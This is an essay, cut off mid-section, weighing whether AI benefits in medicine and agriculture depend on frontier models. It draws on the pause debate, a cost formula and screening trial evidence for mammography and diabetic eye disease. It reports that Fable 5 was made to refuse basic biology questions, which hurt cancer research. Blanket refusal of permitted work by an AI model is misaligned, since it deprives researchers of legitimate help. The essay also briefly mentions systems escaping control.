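# Do the promised benefits of AI in medicine and agriculture depend on frontier models?

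## The promised benefits and what it means for them to need a frontier model

Medicine and farming have used artificial intelligence (AI) for years, mostly as *narrow systems*, which are built and trained for one task or one kind of data. Some look for tumours in mammograms or for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Others forecast the monsoon, or tell weeds from crops so that a sprayer can hit only the weeds. A newer kind of AI is the *general-purpose model*, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks without rebuilding it. The *frontier models* at any given date are the most capable general-purpose models that exist. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete to build the next ones.

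In 2026, the question of whether governments should slow or stop that competition reached the US Congress. Opponents of a pause often point to medicine, and sometimes to food. They argue that a cure that arrives five years late is no use to the people who die in those five years. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the cure needs the model the pause would stop, and the people who make the argument seldom defend that assumption. If a narrow system or an existing general-purpose model can deliver the cure, the pause does those patients little or no harm.

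### The promises

The fullest version of the promise is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His central guess is that powerful AI could give the world "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He expects the "Elimination of most cancer", with deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He covers farming in one short passage, where he suggests that better fertilisers and pesticides, genetic engineering and more efficient supply chains could bring "an AI-driven second Green Revolution". The first was the spread of high-yielding crops and fertiliser in the mid-twentieth century. Amodei calls all of this guesswork and expects many details to prove wrong. He is also less sure of what AI can do about poverty and economic growth, where he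 includes food, than of what it can invent.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Often the same few people make these discoveries, and often they could have made them sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talented researchers limits progress, and that a great many more of them could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

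His 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory experiments through a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He does not mean today's medical software: "I am not talking about AI as merely a tool to analyze data." He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only as a proof of principle from a narrow field. So his promise is by definition about general-purpose models, and about ones more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

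Other heads of AI companies have made shorter promises of the same kind. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) collects several. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks the end of disease may be "within reach" in a decade or so, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to cure diseases at an unprecedented rate, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expects models that diagnose better than most expert clinicians within a couple of years. Topol, a cardiologist who shares much of the enthusiasm, says the specifics remain vague. He thinks AI's largest contribution to medicine so far is the more accurate reading of medical images, because randomised trials have confirmed it. Most of that improvement has come from narrow systems.

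Groups lobbying against AI bans cite both the benefits AI might bring and those it has already brought. In September 2026, when two members of Congress proposed outlawing superintelligence, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied that "Banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" and that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs. In an earlier statement against such bans, ITIF credited the AI systems of the day with breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. Both claims may be true, but the second gives little support to the first. The achievements of existing systems are a reason to keep those systems. These achievements count against a ban on more capable systems only if they have grown with capability and seem likely to keep growing, which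 has to be checked case by case.

### The argument from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a careful case against delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (he deliberately leaves the term loose). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up until the patient dies anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

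He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Suppose that a successful launch cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed launch killed everyone. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

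(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

The general version also allows for a better quality of life. Let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* the quality of life before and after. Then launching is worthwhile if *x* < 1 − (*q₀m₁*)/(*q₁m₀*). The threshold depends heavily on what the cures achieve. If superintelligence let people expect only 60 more years instead of 40, with quality of life unchanged, the threshold would be 33%.

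Bostrom goes on to say that the choice is not really "now or never", since waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, *x*. Once he lets the risk fall over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the starting risk is low. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon falls far enough, and so does very slow progress, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delays are longest when progress is between these extremes, and discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens them somewhat. He prefers to move quickly until such a system exists and then pause briefly before releasing it.

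All of this covers only the interests of people now alive, not those of future generations. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautioned that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must also weigh other important factors. More important here, the gain from launching is so large because, in the model, the death rate stays where it is until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom says that if an effective anti-ageing therapy came first, whether from a lesser AI or from ordinary medical research, the best launch date "could be pushed out considerably". His example is a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. A 50-year wait would then expose people to five years of today's risk plus 45 years at about a tenth of it, or roughly 9.5 years' worth of today's risk. Most people now alive would survive the wait.

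Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. That is fair, but treatments designed by a superintelligence would also face trials and distribution, even if it needed fewer attempts. His model nevertheless lets the death rate drop at the moment of launch.

People often reply to the argument from delay that the hopes for medicine are reasonable but do not require general AI. They argue that specialised systems, each superhuman at its own task and under human control, could cure most diseases and raise harvests without anyone building a system that might escape control. They usually concede that building many specialised systems may be slower and more expensive than building one general system that does the rest of the work itself, and that some benefits might never come. Narrow AI can also be harmful, since a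 model that was good at designing viruses would be dangerous even if it knew little about anything else.

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI, gives a different reply in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and she had her ovaries removed a few weeks before writing the article. Amodei was once her mentor. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because the data come from experiments and trials that cannot run at the speed of a computer. The physician Emilia Javorsky makes a similar argument on the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, though whether biology needs more intelligence remains in dispute. Pierson also thinks that researchers and doctors have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. But she wants delay mainly because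 of everything else that more powerful models would do, and she would welcome them if a cure for cancer were the only result.

She reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, it feared that people might use the model's greater capabilities to make biological weapons, so for a time it blocked answers to most basic biology questions. As a result, the new model was worse for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

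### What a pause would cost

Much of this disagreement is about three quantities, and a rough cost comes from multiplying them:

loss from a pause = yearly benefit × share that depends on the paused capability × years lost

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that AI of every kind would save 100,000 lives a year, and that a pause would delay progress by five years. If all of those lives depend on the models that the pause stops, the loss is 100,000 × 1 × 5 = 500,000 lives. If only 20% do, the loss is 100,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 100,000 lives, because narrow systems and existing models would save the other 400,000 people during the pause. A hundred thousand deaths would still be terrible, and a pause would have to improve safety a lot to justify them, but the loss is a fifth of the one usually given in the argument from delay.

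Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Anyone who multiplies that figure by the length of a pause has set the share at 100%, perhaps without noticing. They have assumed that the paused AI would have prevented every death in the world from its first day, and that nothing else would have prevented any.

The years lost need not equal the length of the pause either. Suppose promising drugs are already waiting for places in clinical trials, and the backlog would take two years to clear. A five-year pause in AI then delays patients by three years, and at a share of 20% the loss falls to 60,000 lives. The years lost could also exceed the planned pause if it became permanent. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks that unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that a society that believed the technology was so valuable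 would hardly forget to restart it, and that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

The formula holds the yearly benefit constant, so it understates the loss from a pause if each new model would have brought more than the last. It also leaves out any safety gained from the pause, Bostrom's *x*, which has to be weighed against the loss.

### Three kinds of dependence

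The share of promised benefits that depend on frontier models is hard to estimate, and a yes or no for each benefit is too crude. A benefit has *direct dependence* when only a model at today's frontier can deliver it. It has *dependence on an earlier frontier* when it needed a general-purpose model that was once at the frontier, but cheaper or smaller models have since matched that model. It has *indirect dependence* when it comes from a narrow system that frontier models, or the companies that make them, helped to build, run or pay for.

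A pause would affect these kinds of dependence differently. Suppose that a clinic's chatbot works as well on a small model today as it did on the best model of three years ago. Its patients would lose nothing if new frontier models stopped now, but they would not have the chatbot if new frontier models had stopped four years ago. People who want faster development can fairly say that today's cheap model exists because somebody once built an expensive one. The effect of a pause is harder to estimate when the dependence is indirect. If a frontier model only saved the programmers some time, a pause would slow them down. If a frontier company's profits paid for the whole project, a pause might end it.

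A pause on training new models would leave today's frontier models in service, so benefits that depend directly on them would continue. Only benefits that need a model better than today's would be delayed. No trial can measure those benefits yet, but existing cases offer indirect evidence. It is reasonable to expect further gains from the next model where results have improved with each more capable model up to the present, and less reasonable where results levelled off some time ago.

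Some systems are hard to classify. Topol describes Delphi-2M, which forecasts which diseases a person will get over the next twenty years, and when. Its makers based it on GPT-2, an early, small language model from OpenAI, and developed and tested it on the health records of 400,000 people in Britain and nearly two million in Denmark. It is a narrow system because it does one job with one kind of data, but its design comes from a general-purpose model, so it depends indirectly on what was the frontier in 2019.

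A *specialised language model*, nearer the middle, is a language model, or a product built around one, that its makers have adapted to a single field through further training, a library of documents or added software. Many such products run on a general-purpose model. A medical chatbot of this sort needs a frontier model if it would do worse with an older or smaller one.

*Model scale* means the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, together with the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Scale is separate from breadth, since a narrow system can be large and a general-purpose model can be small enough to run on a laptop.

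### A mark that moves

Every statement about the frontier needs a date, because abilities that only the most expensive model has soon become cheap. Engineers learn to get the same performance from smaller models, and computing gets cheaper. GPT-2 was among the strongest language models in 2019, and by 2026 Topol described it as an early precursor with relatively few parameters. Price matters as much as size. If the cost of a given level of ability fell tenfold a year, to take an invented figure, an answer that cost a farm advice service a dollar would cost a cent two years later.

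Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are some way behind the frontier. Benchmark scores are the usual measure of this gap, but a hospital or a farm advice service may find a larger gap in practice, or none.

For a ministry of health with little money, falling prices can matter more than advances at the frontier. A benefit that depends directly on a frontier model this year may need only a free, downloadable model a few years from now. Whether prices would keep falling during a pause depends on how governments wrote the rules. A ban on training larger models would still let engineers make existing ones cheaper, but a ban on AI research in general would not.

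### The Sanders–Casar bill

A proposed US law shows how much depends on that wording. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government.

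Because the first definition includes the word "match", a general-purpose model that only equalled people across a broad range of tasks would meet it, although superintelligence ordinarily means something well beyond human ability. Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

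The bill also bans any system that has one of six "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen, a critic, quotes the first in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026): "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Since the sponsors have said that current models can do both, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already make. If that reading is right, the share in the formula must include everything today's frontier models do for patients and farmers, as well as what better ones might do later.

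According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible "medical breakthroughs". Yet the sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow systems, and neither Roll Call nor Reason mentions one. A program that reads mammograms falls outside the first definition of superintelligence because it has no broad range of abilities. But one of the precursor traits, as Roll Call describes it, is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons, and a narrow model for designing proteins or viruses might conceivably have that without being good at anything else. Unless the statute's wording limits the traits to general systems, the ban could cover some of the narrow AI that is meant to keep providing benefits during a pause.

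Casar now favours a shorter bill in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would put far fewer existing medical and farming tools at risk.

### Measuring a benefit

Even once we know which kind of dependence matters, someone still has to show that a system helps. A benefit's *limiting factor* is whatever most holds it back. This may be the model's ability, but it may just as easily be data, trials, staff or money, in which case a better model will not do much.

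Researchers usually begin evaluating AI that looks for disease with two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose 1,000 women attend a screening clinic and 10 of them have cancer. A test that flags 9 of those 10 has a sensitivity of 90%, and if it clears 891 of the 990 healthy women, its specificity is also 90%. Even so, only one in twelve of the women it calls back is ill, because it flags 99 healthy women along with the 9 who have cancer. Raising the specificity to 95% would spare about 50 healthy women a frightening letter and a second appointment, while raising the sensitivity to 100% would find one more cancer.

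## Breast cancer screening

Real screening finds fewer cancers than the 10 per 1,000 women in that example. In southern Sweden, radiologists find about five using the usual method, *double reading*, in which two radiologists look at every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The second catches some cancers that the first misses. European guidelines recommend double reading, but many countries have too few breast radiologists.

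Even two radiologists miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds, so their number is a good measure of how well a programme works.

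The strongest evidence on AI in breast cancer screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of about 105,900 women. It tested Transpara, a narrow system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

### How Transpara works

Transpara's core is a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition program that passes small filters over a picture to pick out simple patterns such as edges, then combines these into larger ones, such as the outline of a lump. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that ScreenPoint developed version 1.7, which the trial used, with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included more than 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy. For some of these cancers, the company also had earlier mammograms in which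 the tumour was visible but radiologists had missed it.

The network looks for suspicious calcium deposits and soft tissue, and scores each suspicious area. The highest score determines the woman's overall score, from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of women get each overall score. A 10 therefore means that a woman's mammograms look more suspicious than about nine in ten others, not that she probably has cancer.

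Radiologists made the final decision on every examination in the trial. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. Transpara also flagged roughly the most suspicious 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the alarm was plainly false. When an examination scored 8 or more, they first judged the images unaided and then switched on the software's marks.

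The scores separated the women well by cancer risk. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 490 had the extra flag, and they had 136 of the group's 244 cancers. The 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 had six cancers, about one for every 5,000 examinations that a radiologist read.

### The Swedish trial

Enrolment ran from April 2021 to 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the results after two years of follow-up.

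| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. From the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 months to do the readings saved.

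Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and detecting them, known as *overdiagnosis*, can lead to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. However, the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which doctors most want to find them.

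The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate. The researchers designed MASAI as a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. This made sense because a method that cuts reading by almost half would be worth having even if it found no more cancers. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, a ratio of 1.20.

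The observed ratio was 1.55 ÷ 1.76 = 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading. But chance can easily shift counts as small as 82 and 93. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The interval also includes 1.00, which would mean no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten.

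The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), set a separate condition for calling AI superior, a rate that was lower by a statistically and clinically significant margin. The trial did not meet this condition and was too small to have had much chance of doing so. By the standard formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues acknowledged that MASAI "was not powered to show superiority". ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* nevertheless puts the "12% reduction" in its headline.

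The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from 11 fewer interval cancers. If some of the 76 were overdiagnosed, they raised the sensitivity without helping anyone.

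The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although two large random groups should develop about the same number. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers. The rest must be tumours that radiologists caught early or tumours that would otherwise never have been noticed. Later screening rounds could help to tell these apart, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time, but MASAI covered only one round. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial was also not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

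Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says the barrier to adoption is rather low, since a clinic mostly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) models a lifetime of screening at a hospital in Linköping that has used Transpara since 2021. For every 1,000 women, it estimates that the software saves €20,703 of radiologists' reading time, slightly less than the €20,840 licence cost. It still predicts a total saving of €59,320, because treatment costs less when doctors find cancer early. But it assumes that each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halves the interval cancer rate. MASAI found only a 12% reduction,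 which may be due to chance, so the predicted saving looks too high.

### AI in the German programme

Germany has tried AI on more women than Sweden, but with a weaker study design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could use a system from the German company Vara. The system also consists of convolutional networks, which the company trained and validated on more than 2 million images. It labels a little over half of all examinations as normal. If a radiologist judges an examination normal but the system rates it as highly suspicious, an alert requires the radiologist to look again.

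Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open the images in Vara's viewer or their old one, so the women were not assigned at random. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used Vara. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read all the examinations labelled normal quickly in Vara and then returned to the old viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first zoom in on all four images together. The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations, which made AI look less useful than it was.

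The researchers had to drop their planned analysis. Their new one gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, given the AI label and which radiologists read them. It found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, which could be chance. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the measured gain comes from the adjustment. The adjustment seems sound, since it showed almost no effect when the researchers tested it on a made-up intervention that should have had none. The Swedish trial is still better evidence because it needed no such adjustment.

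In situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women in Germany. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Vara's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whose mammograms a radiologist had first judged normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that Vara had labelled normal. The researchers had not yet counted interval cancers.

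In a smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), Transpara served as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who did not see its results until they had finished. The study found 115 cancers among 15,356 women. Transpara caught 10 that both radiologists had missed, including nine invasive cancers of a type that usually grows slowly. It missed 13 that a radiologist caught, including four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. Adding Transpara also increased the number of women recalled from 689 to 838.

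### How large the models are

ScreenPoint has not published the number of parameters in Transpara or the amount of computing used to train it. Lehnen and colleagues note that the company has not disclosed the details of its training data either. But the software can run on a hospital's own server, as it did in the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*.

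Published mammography networks give some idea of Transpara's likely size. GMIC, a research network from New York University, first scans the whole image with little computation to find suspicious regions, then examines those closely and combines the two results. This suits mammograms, which are very detailed and in which a tumour may take up a tiny area. Geras (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, used a dataset of more than a million images and reports that GMIC was more accurate than ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network with about 21 million parameters, and needed 78% less graphics memory. GPT-3, the leading language model of the same year, had 175 billion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as ResNet-34. Even if Transpara is several times larger than these research networks, it would still be far smaller than a frontier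 model.

### What a better version adds

ScreenPoint released version 2.1 of its AI model for clinical use in December 2024, with a changed design and more training data. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran it and version 1.7 on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). They knew which women had cancer because radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening and another 200 had appeared between screenings, as interval cancers.

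The new version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For these cancers, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.949 to 0.976. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. In a programme like MASAI, the higher scores would send more women with cancer to a second radiologist.

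Version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers. Version 2.1 gave it to 89, after raising 23 cancers to a 10 and lowering 24 others from it. Version 2.1 also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2% with version 1.7.

Screening has the most to gain from finding these interval cancers, since two radiologists had missed all of them. Lång and colleagues cite research in which 20–30% of interval cancers had highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The others had fainter signs or none, and no model can find a tumour that has not yet formed. One update of one product cannot show that models can improve no further, and no radiologist acted on either version's scores, so the effect on patients is uncertain. Still, the better model did not bring the improvement that screening most needs. What a mammogram can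 show may limit detection of the remaining cancers.

### General-purpose models as readers

General-purpose models can analyse images too, and researchers have tested several on mammograms. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model when it was released in August 2025. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it, without extra training or worked examples, on multiple-choice questions about images from four public collections, such as whether a finding suggested cancer. It answered 52–64% correctly, while specialised systems exceed 80%. But it beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of 2024, by 10 to 40 percentage points, so general-purpose models were improving quickly.

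The models of early 2026 were still less accurate than radiologists. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) showed mammograms of 179 women to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark, and to three radiologists with five to nine years' experience. The radiologists were right about whether a woman needed a biopsy 85–90% of the time, compared with 61–75% for the models.

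The best models did much better on another task, estimating the probability that a woman had cancer, if the researchers gave them an outline that a person had drawn around the suspicious area. With the outlines, Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.874 and Muse Spark 0.834, compared with 0.805 to 0.883 for the radiologists, who had no outlines. But finding the suspicious area is most of the job in screening, and without outlines the models' AUCs were between 0.656 and 0.728.

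In the same experiment, the radiologists' AUCs rose to between 0.886 and 0.941 when they also saw images taken after an injection of contrast dye, which highlights the blood vessels that feed a tumour. This improvement among people already good at the task fits the idea that the ordinary mammogram is a large part of the problem.

Neither test resembles screening, where more than 99% of women are healthy. A model that cleared only three in four healthy women would recall about 250 of every 1,000 women screened, while the Swedish radiologists using AI recalled 21. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since, and one may catch up with the specialised systems. Even if one does, screening programmes can already get the benefit measured in Sweden from software that existed in 2021, so pausing frontier development would not take it away.

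The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several AI products for mammography, including Transpara. By July 2025 its public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. When the FDA updated the list in October 2023, it stated that no device on it used generative AI or ran on a large language model. By 2025 the agency was looking for a way to label devices that use these technologies.

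## Screening for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so the software saved time for specialists the country already had. Many people with diabetes or tuberculosis (TB) live where there are few or no specialists. A nurse may be able to photograph their eyes or X-ray their chests, but somebody still has to read the images. Narrow systems can now read them for both diseases, in some cases with no doctor involved until the patient needs treatment.

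### IDx-DR

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx. It was the first diagnostic AI that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

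A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, a first program checks whether the four pictures are clear and show the right area. If they don't, the operator has up to three attempts to retake them, then widens the pupils with eye drops and has three more. Once the pictures pass, a second program reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should be tested again in a year.

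The second program contains separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of these detectors are convolutional networks, like Transpara. IDx trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines their outputs into the result. IDx has not published a parameter count. The analysis runs in the cloud, so the clinic needs an internet connection.

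Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours' training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients, and specialist readers in Wisconsin graded them. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87% sensitivity), including all 16 with the most advanced form. It cleared 556 of the other 621 (90% specificity). In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had found only 33% to 73% of cases of more than mild retinopathy.

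IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company. The figures leave out 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR could not grade and 40 who had no complete expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 81%.

A nearly identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to a stricter comparison with experts' pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. A more powerful network would not remove either cause. Measured sensitivity also depends on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that, among Dutch patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one grading scale and 68% by another.

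According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The company also accepts legal liability for the system's results, which is unusual and removes one reason for a family doctor to avoid using it.

### From a result to an appointment

Screening saves sight only if the people it flags then see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues' *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial that compared an AI examination with the usual referral to an eye doctor among young people with diabetes. Everyone in the AI group completed screening, but only 22% of the control group did. The software flagged 25 participants, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months.

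The researchers compare this 64% with the control group's 22%, but the 64% covers only patients who had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the 22% covers everyone the clinic had sent for a routine check. The rise in screening is the more convincing result. Its effect on sight is uncertain, because none of the 18 control patients who saw an eye doctor had the disease, and a specialist who reviewed the AI group's images estimated that the software wrongly flagged about a fifth of healthy patients.

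A randomised trial in Rwanda made a fairer comparison, among adults who all needed a referral. Attendance was 51.5% among those who got the software's result on the spot and 39.6% among those who waited for a human grader. Across six studies, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral when AI assisted the screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The effect varied widely and was largest where clinics had switched from referring everyone to referring only those who needed it. Four of the six studies also used counselling or other encouragement. The software therefore accounts for only part of the increase, though a nurse can counsel a patient on the spot only if the result is ready.

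### Google's system in Thailand and India

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, only 200 of whom specialise in the retina. Google tested a system in the country's national screening programme that its researchers had first described in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. The 2016 version was a convolutional network, Inception-v3, with about 24 million parameters, which Google trained on 128,175 retinal photographs. In a later study at two Indian eye hospitals, the system found 89% of the patients who needed a referral at one hospital and 92% at the other. Google says clinics had used it for more than 600,000 screenings by late 2024.

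The first large Thai test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from the national programme. All were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show what would happen when a nurse took an unclear one.

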